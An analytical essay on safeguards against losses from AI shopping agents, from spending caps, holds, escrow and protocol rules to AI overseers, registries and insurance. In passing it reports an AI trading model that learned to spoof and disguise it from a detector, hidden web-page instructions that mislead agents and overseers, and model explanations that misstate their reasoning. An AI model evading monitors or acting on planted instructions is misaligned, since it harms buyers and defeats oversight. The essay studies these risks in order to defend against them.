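Even a successful case against a large agent provider starts after its customers have lost money. Lawyers, economists and computer scientists have proposed ways to prevent such losses, respond to them faster, or make sure somebody can pay for them. A few, such as spending caps, are already on sale. Most exist only in papers and draft rules, and nobody has tried them on large numbers of real purchases, so the best evidence for a design usually comes from a similar, older system.

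### Limits set in advance

Busch would vary the rules according to whether the consumer reviews each purchase. An agent that asks before it buys could have fairly light rules, because the consumer still has a chance to catch a mistake. An agent that buys on its own within preset limits would face stricter design requirements, and might also need fresh confirmation for purchases above a certain value or for certain kinds of product.

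An agent's purchases above a set amount would wait for its owner's approval, which can stop a large mistake before it happens. A cap on the total amount at risk would still limit losses, however long people took to respond.

European payment law already uses thresholds like this against fraud. A bank may skip the extra identity check for online payments of up to €30, but only until those payments total €100 or there have been five of them. European authorities reported in 2024 that card fraud was about ten times as common when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the check may not apply. Payments abroad are also riskier for other reasons, and the figure measures fraud rather than mistakes by agents.

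A limit on total unapproved spending matters as much as a limit on each purchase. If an agent has to ask only about purchases over $100, it can buy nine $90 items for $810 without asking. If it also has to ask before its unapproved purchases exceed $300 in total, it must stop for confirmation at the fourth item. Agents could also be required to ask about categories of products whose purchase is hard to undo. It is arguably more important to confirm a $90 concert ticket than a $200 coat that the buyer can return.

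People may approve too readily when prompted, as many did in the approval experiments. The cap still protects a careless owner, but it doesn't prevent bad deals below that limit, and a seller who learns the budget can raise the price to match. Tomašev and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods that show a statement is true without revealing anything else. An agent could prove that it can afford a $900 coat without disclosing that its owner would pay $1,500. However, an agent that knows its budget could still reveal it while haggling.

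Another possible design is a separate currency for agents. People would exchange ordinary money for it, with some human oversight, so that trouble among agents would have less effect on everyone else. For a shopper, this would work much like a prepaid card, which needs no new currency.

### Deliberate delay

A holding period delays when a purchase becomes final. The agent places the order and the buyer receives a notice, but the shop waits for a set time, such as an hour, before shipping the goods or collecting the money. If the buyer or a monitoring program objects within that time, the order is cancelled. Card payments already allow this, because the bank can reserve the money when the customer orders and the shop can collect it later.

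If every order waits for *H* seconds, and someone notices the fault and stops the agent after *T* seconds, they can also cancel all the orders from the last *H* seconds. The basic loss formula becomes

*L* = *r* × *e* × *a* × max(0, *T* − *H*)

In the earlier example, a fault cost a company's customers $80 a second, or $216,000 in 45 minutes. A half-hour hold would reduce the loss to $72,000, and an hour's hold would prevent it. But a hold is of little use without fast detection. If nobody notices the fault for 14 days, an hour's hold saves only $288,000 out of about $97 million.

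Exchanges can halt trading and Britain allows suspicious payments to be delayed, which shows that fast systems can tolerate pauses. But a hold on every purchase would inconvenience people who need a taxi or the last seat on a flight. It would also let agents place the same order at ten shops, each of which would reserve the goods, and then cancel nine of the orders.

Shops could limit free cancellations, but only if they can tell that ten agents belong to one person. Tomašev and colleagues discuss ways to prove that an account belongs to a unique human, including iris scans and networks in which people vouch for each other. They discuss these methods for other purposes, such as sharing out benefits fairly, and requiring an iris scan to buy shoes seems excessive. Holding only large or unusual orders would be simpler.

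Escrow delays payment until after delivery. Alipay, the Chinese payment service, began this way in the early 2000s. It held the buyer's money until the buyer confirmed that the goods had arrived, which helped strangers trade on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao. Escrow works well against sellers who never deliver, but it helps less when the agent chose badly, because the seller has kept its promise and has a fair claim to the money.

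Reversible settlement lets a payment go through but allows it to be undone. In 2022 the Stanford researchers Kaili Wang, Qinchen Wang and Dan Boneh designed reversible versions of common cryptocurrency tokens. For a short period after a payment, the sender can ask a group of independent judges to freeze the tokens. The judges have to freeze them quickly, but can take longer to hear evidence and decide whether to return them.

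This would give stablecoin users something closer to a chargeback. Sellers may object that they cannot safely spend the money until the period ends, and they could refuse to ship until then, which would turn the design back into a holding period. Swindlers could also file false claims, as they already do in Brazil. The researchers were also concerned with theft, so the judges would need other rules to decide whether an agent had bought the wrong shoes.

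### Legal duties written into commerce protocols

Busch uses the phrase "compliance by protocol" for building consumer law into the technical standards that agents and merchants share. Lawmakers would decide, for example, that every offer must state the total price and the buyer's right to withdraw. The protocol would require a field for each, and an agent's software would reject any offer that left one out. The rule could become largely self-enforcing, because an offer that broke it would not lead to a sale.

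EU law requires a withdrawal button on shops' websites, but an agent that orders through a protocol doesn't use the website. Busch suggests an equivalent withdrawal interface for software. The agent would send the order number and a notice of withdrawal, and the shop's system would return a dated receipt.

This would shorten the time between noticing a mistake and acting on it. It might be most useful for correcting faults that affect many people. If a faulty update led 2,500 customers to make one wrong purchase each, the agent's provider could, with their prior permission, withdraw from all 2,500 contracts within minutes of finding the fault. At present, each customer would have to notice the purchase and withdraw separately.

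Shops might reasonably fear that agents would withdraw from a purchase whenever the price fell and then order again. EU law gives shops some protection by letting them charge buyers for return postage and reduce refunds for goods used too heavily. Neither rule covers the cost of packing and checking thousands of extra parcels. A withdrawal interface also doesn't help with purchases that the withdrawal right excludes, such as most event tickets.

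A protocol could also include duties that the agent's provider owes to its customers. Busch raises the possibility of "loyalty by design", which would require the provider to deal with conflicts of interest when it builds the agent. In 2025 the European Law Institute, a body of legal scholars and practitioners, published model rules that would make providers disclose such conflicts. Busch has co-written work about these rules and sits on two European Commission expert groups in the field. Disclosure would come before the purchase, when it can still affect the choice of agent, but the provider of a biased agent could comply with a sentence that few people read.

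The Legal Context Protocol would record each sale, so the buyer and seller would not have to argue later about which terms they had agreed to or who should decide a dispute. This could save weeks at the start of a case, but it would not stop a faulty agent.

### Private standards and public law

Companies such as Google and Stripe write most of the existing protocols. If courts and agencies come to depend on the records and options these protocols provide, the companies will in effect decide which rights are easy to use. For example, a field that names who settles disputes could default to the seller's preferred arbitrator.

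How much this matters depends on which law applies to the transaction. Since 2011, the US Supreme Court has upheld arbitration clauses that rule out class actions. In the EU, unfair terms do not bind consumers. A seller that directs its business at a consumer's country also generally cannot avoid that country's mandatory protections by choosing foreign law. The same protocol could therefore leave an American buyer with far fewer options than a German buyer.

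Card networks are the best evidence that private rules need not weaken consumer protection. Their rules give buyers a faster remedy than any court, and in some respects a more generous one than the law requires. But by the mid-1970s Congress had limited cardholders' liability for unauthorised charges and given them rights to dispute billing errors, so the networks added to legal rights they could not remove.

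European product law offers another way to divide the work. Legislators set the requirements, private standards bodies write the technical details at the Commission's request, and a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the law. The EU's highest court ruled in 2016 that such standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 that the public must have access to them. Companies still have more money and staff for standards committees than consumer groups do. Busch also warns that Europe cannot translate its rules effectively until it is clearer which protocols will prevail, and by then the protocols' designers may be reluctant to change them.

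### The EU's Digital Fairness Act

Busch hoped that the Digital Fairness Act would close the most urgent gaps. The Commission proposed the Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation. Each member state had to write the directive into national law, but the regulation would apply directly.

The proposed EU Digital Fairness Act includes rules on AI agents that act on people's behalf, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, thinks these rules deserve their own analysis. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) also leaves open how well the proposal would protect people who use agents.

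Busch wanted the law to close three especially urgent gaps by clarifying whether contracts concluded by agents are valid, protecting the agents themselves from manipulation, and settling whether an agent can acknowledge an obligation to pay. The rule on acknowledging that obligation is in the Consumer Rights Directive, which the Commission proposes to amend separately.

EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 of the proposal would generally ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The ban would cover every trader with an online interface, not just large platforms. A web page with hidden instructions for shopping agents deceives software, and the consumer may never see it. A court could still find that the page distorted the consumer's economic behaviour,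 since the consumer ends up paying for something else, but the ban does not state this explicitly.

Enforcement would become more centralised because the Commission could investigate widespread infringements itself and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. German legal and media scholars quoted in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) see the act as an important update if authorities enforce it consistently.

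The Digital Fairness Act took more than two years to get from published review to proposal. The European Commission published its review of consumer law, the Fitness Check, in October 2024. According to the explanatory memorandum in the Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the review covered 2017 to 2023, before shopping agents reached a mass market. A public consultation ran from July to October 2025 (RPC, *European Commission consults on the Digital Fairness Act*). Busch expected the proposal in the third quarter of 2026, but it came in November.

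The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions on the act. It would apply 12 months after it enters into force, so it cannot apply before the end of 2027 even if they approve it immediately. EU laws of this size usually take well over a year to negotiate, so a more realistic date is 2029, five years after the review.

One article would let the Commission add practices to the list of banned deceptive designs without a new law. If it found shops using a new trick against agents, it might ban the trick within months. Sibony and colleagues want this power to cover the whole list of banned practices, not only the digital ones. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute over how much legislators may delegate in this way.

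Domínguez de Olazábal objects that the proposal often leaves people to protect themselves. For addictive features such as autoplay, it mainly requires companies to provide an off switch. The Commission considered requiring these features to be off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models. A law could similarly let agents buy without confirmation unless the owner objects, or only after the owner has switched that ability on.

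### AI systems that watch other AI systems

Tomašev and colleagues propose a three-level system of oversight. AI overseers would monitor transactions as they happen, enforce simple rules and flag anything that looked like fraud, manipulation or a wider breakdown. An automated adjudicator would then examine the flagged cases, and could temporarily freeze an account or transaction and collect the relevant records. Human experts would decide only the cases that were new, complicated or especially important.

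This could shorten every part of the response lag, because software would detect the problem, make the first decision and stop the agent. The freeze would prevent further losses while people took their time over the final ruling. In Brazil's payment system, software similarly traces and freezes stolen money before banks assess the claim.

The system needs tamper-proof records of what each agent did, in a format investigators can interpret. Tomašev and colleagues recommend trying such designs first in supervised pilots, such as one managing a university campus's electricity supply. They have not built the system, and a campus grid would not test the hardest problem in shopping, recognising a purchase the agent's owner did not want.

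*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) applies a similar idea to banks and trading firms. Small programs beside each AI model would block forbidden actions within milliseconds. The firm would combine the programs' reports to spot faults that affected several models, and independent auditors would run their own checks. The most novel part is a set of AI agents, run by the regulator, that would search anonymised data from many firms for patterns no single firm could see.

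A regulator that received daily counts of disputes for each agent could help detect shopping errors scattered across many shops and banks. If 2,500 people each disputed one strange purchase, each bank might see only a handful of apparently unrelated complaints, but the regulator would see 2,500 complaints about the same agent. This alarm suits retail better than a stock exchange's circuit breaker because it works even when no price moves.

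Kurshan and colleagues illustrate their design with spoofing, which means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel. In one earlier simulation, an AI model that generated orders learned to spoof and to disguise the spoofing as legitimate trading. Researchers then trained a second program to detect spoofing, and the first could escape detection only by trading legitimately. In another simulation, by Byrd, a program trained to maximise profit learned to spoof on its own, and feedback during training greatly reduced the spoofing.

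These results show that software can detect some misconduct that a circuit breaker would miss, but they come from simulated markets and involve a known offence. Nobody has combined this software with the regulator's agents or the auditors, and Kurshan and colleagues only suggest where each program would fit.

The proposed regulator could also send compulsory updates to every firm's controls. This would bring new rules into force quickly, but a faulty update would reach every firm too. In July 2024, a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. Sending each update to a few firms first would reduce the danger, but the rules would take effect more slowly.

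The regulator would also need data, staff and computers. American brokers did not begin reporting to the shared record of stock trading until ten years after the Flash Crash, and that task was easier because almost every order passed through a registered broker. An agent provider or card network could build a similar alarm much sooner, but a provider may be slow to report a fault it would have to pay for.

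### Overseers that make the same mistakes

An AI overseer adds little if it fails in the same cases as the agent. Suppose agents make 1,000 wrong purchases and an overseer misses 10% of them, or 100. A second overseer that also misses 10%, but independently of the first, reduces the number to 10. If it misses the same cases as the first, 100 wrong purchases still get through, however many copies the company adds.

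An AI overseer can share the blind spots of the agent it oversees. This has already happened on a small scale in Anthropic's office shop, where the AI manager shared many of the AI shopkeeper's blind spots. Models from different families share fewer errors, but still a substantial number.

Kurshan and colleagues propose combining different types of control, from fixed rules to AI agents, and buying them from different suppliers. The fixed rules are the more convincing part of this proposal. A short program that counts identical orders, for example, can't misread product descriptions because it doesn't use them. Using different suppliers may help less, since Ross and colleagues found that more capable models behaved more alike even when different companies had developed them.

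Giving an overseer different information from the agent may matter as much as using a different model. Hidden text on a web page that tricks the agent could also trick an overseer reading the same page, but it cannot directly affect one that receives only the owner's instructions, the product code and the price. However, that overseer would miss a problem that appears only in the product description, such as a shoe's narrow fit. Using both kinds of overseer is probably best, but experiments with real purchases would be needed to measure how many errors each one catches.

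### False alarms

An overseer that is right most of the time can still be wrong about most of the purchases it stops, because wrong purchases are rare. Suppose it checks 10 million purchases a day, of which one in a thousand is wrong, and it stops 95% of the wrong ones and 1% of the good ones. It would stop 9,500 wrong purchases and 99,900 good ones, so more than nine in ten of the stopped purchases would be good.

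If staff spent five minutes on each case, the company would need more than 1,100 full-time reviewers. If the false alarm rate were reduced to 0.1%, the held orders would include about as many good purchases as wrong ones. The automated adjudicator that Tomašev and colleagues propose could filter cases before people saw them, but it might discard some real faults.

The harm from a false alarm depends on whether the order is delayed or refused. If each wrong purchase would have cost $200, holding the 9,500 wrong ones prevents losses of $1.9 million a day. The holds are then worthwhile if the delay costs each of the 99,900 good orders less than about $19. Delaying a pair of shoes by an hour costs the buyer far less than that, but a refusal that makes someone miss a flight costs more.

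Mistaken blocks would probably hurt new and small sellers most, because an overseer that looks for unusual transactions has little history to compare theirs with. A payment firm that must cover bad purchases, but loses nothing when it blocks a good one, also has reason to block too many. Regulators could require firms to publish how often they stop orders that later prove legitimate, or to compensate sellers for long mistaken freezes. Either rule would give firms a reason to make their alarms more accurate rather than just more sensitive.

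### Registration and somebody to pay

An AI agent is easier to stop if everyone knows who owns it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, in which every agent is listed in an independent legal registry under the name of a responsible person or company. This owner attaches contracts, and through them the relevant laws, in a form that software can apply. Before each action, the system checks whether the contracts and laws permit it. The owner can also revoke the agent's permission to act.

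Registering agents mainly makes it faster to find someone who can stop an agent and helps the victim identify whom to sue. It does little to detect a bad purchase. AP2 already links an order to the person who confirmed it. Blycha and colleagues argue that existing protocols can show that an agent had technical permission, but not who is legally responsible for the agent.

Finance offers a working precedent for requiring AI agents to be registered. After the 2008 crisis, regulators created a worldwide system of identity codes, called legal entity identifiers (LEIs), for companies that trade. Since 2018, European rules have generally required investment firms to obtain a client company's code before trading for it, a policy called "no LEI, no trade". The policy succeeded because the firms that carry out trades can refuse them. Merchants and payment firms could similarly refuse unregistered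 agents, and Tomašev and colleagues mention the possibility of outlawing transactions with them. But a shop cannot always distinguish an agent filling in web forms from a human customer.

Turning the law into software is harder than keeping a register. A program can easily apply a $500 limit or a 14-day deadline, but not a duty to take reasonable care. Blycha and colleagues would have programs interpret the meaning of some clauses, which brings back the risk of shared errors. They say the design's limits include drafting problems and participants outside the system, and that testing it in practice is one of the questions still open.

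Revoking an agent's permissions may also fail when it is needed. Websites prove their identity with digital certificates that the issuer can revoke, but browsers have never checked for revocation reliably. The industry has increasingly relied on certificates that expire sooner. Agents' permissions could also expire sooner, as AP2 already recommends for its open mandates.

In the United States, Senator Mark Warner has prepared a draft AI AGENT Act. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its current term ends on 3 January 2027 would have to be reintroduced.

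A register does not help victims if the registered company has no money. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the law could treat a group of cooperating agents as a single accountable entity, much like a company. Victims would then not have to prove which agent caused the loss, but the entity would need assets to pay them. The money could come from compulsory insurance or from a bond, which is money set aside in advance for claims.

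Insurance can also restore the incentive to take care. In the earlier example, a firm with $800,000 skipped a $100,000 safety check, even though it would have removed a one-in-ten yearly chance of a $2 million loss. If the firm had to insure against the whole loss, an insurer would need to charge at least $200,000 a year without the check and very little with it. The check would then save the firm money, provided the insurer could confirm that it worked.

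Such protection can work when a company fails, as it did in the travel industry. After the tour operator Thomas Cook collapsed in 2019, a British scheme financed by travel firms helped bring home about 140,000 customers and refunded hundreds of thousands of bookings, so customers did not have to sue an insolvent company.

Insurers have less experience with agents, and correlated errors are a particular problem for them because thousands of claims could arrive at once. In late 2025 several large American insurers sought permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies, though a few specialist firms had begun to offer cover. An exposure cap would also help insurers, because one that knows the most each agent can spend can calculate its greatest possible loss without a reliable estimate of how often agents fail.

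### Reasons and appeals

Holds, refusals and revoked registrations can seriously harm someone who has done nothing wrong. A small shop that cannot receive payments from the most popular shopping agent may go out of business before a court hears its case. Anyone who automates these decisions therefore needs to give the shop reasons it can challenge and give a person the power to reverse the decision.

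Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the harm automated decisions can do without adequate oversight. From the mid-2010s, the government automatically averaged people's annual income and used the results to claim that they had received too much in welfare payments. This faulty method affected hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom had to disprove debts that had no sound basis. The process was fast, but the government took years to end it, and the official inquiry reported in 2023.

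European law already contains suitable safeguards. Large online platforms must explain why they suspend a seller and may not leave complaints about such decisions entirely to software. Data protection law also gives people a right to human intervention in certain automated decisions that significantly affect them. These safeguards do not cover every automated hold, especially holds that affect a company rather than a person.

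An overseer's explanation has to match how it made the decision. Language models can give fluent reasons that do not reflect how they reached an answer, so an overseer should record the data it used and the rule it applied. Kurshan and colleagues would also record which version of the rules was in force, to help an appeal body find every other decision affected by the same mistake.

Appeals take time, but the first response doesn't have to wait for them. Judges already issue temporary restraining orders before hearing both sides, because the orders soon expire. An automated hold could likewise lapse after a day, for example, unless a person reviewed it and gave reasons to extend it. If 1% of the 99,900 mistaken holds in the earlier example led to an appeal, there would be about 1,000 appeals a day, which a system like eBay's could handle but an ordinary tribunal could not.

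### Which harms each design addresses

None of the designs in the table would do much about pricing software that raises prices without an agreement between sellers. The entries for the other harms assume that each design works as its supporters intend.

| Design | One agent repeats an order | One unsuitable purchase within the mandate | Small errors spread across many buyers | An agent secretly favours certain sellers | The responsible firm is unknown or insolvent |
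|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure cap | Limits the loss | No help | Limits each buyer's loss, but not the total | No help | Limits what the buyer can lose |
| Confirmation above a set value | Helps if the rule counts running totals | Helps if the buyer spots the problem | Misses most small purchases | Little help | No help |
| Holding period | Helps if someone notices in time | Helps if someone notices in time | Helps if someone notices in time | No help | Little help |
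| Escrow | Little help | Little help | Little help | No help | Protects against sellers who do not deliver |
| Withdrawal interface | Helps with returnable goods | Helps with returnable goods | Allows mass cancellation | No help | No help |
| Loyalty duties for agent providers | No help | May improve choices | Little help | Main purpose | No help |
| AI overseers with human review | Can stop the agent quickly | Helps if the overseer knows what the buyer wanted | Helps if one overseer sees many buyers | May help if it sees rival offers | No help |
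| Regulator-run agents | Little help | No help | Can reveal the common cause | May reveal a pattern | No help |
| Registry | Speeds up the search for the owner | No help | Identifies the common provider | No help | Identifies the firm |
| Compulsory insurance or bond | Pays if the firm is liable | Pays if the firm is liable | Pays valid claims up to the limit | Little help | Pays if the firm is insolvent |
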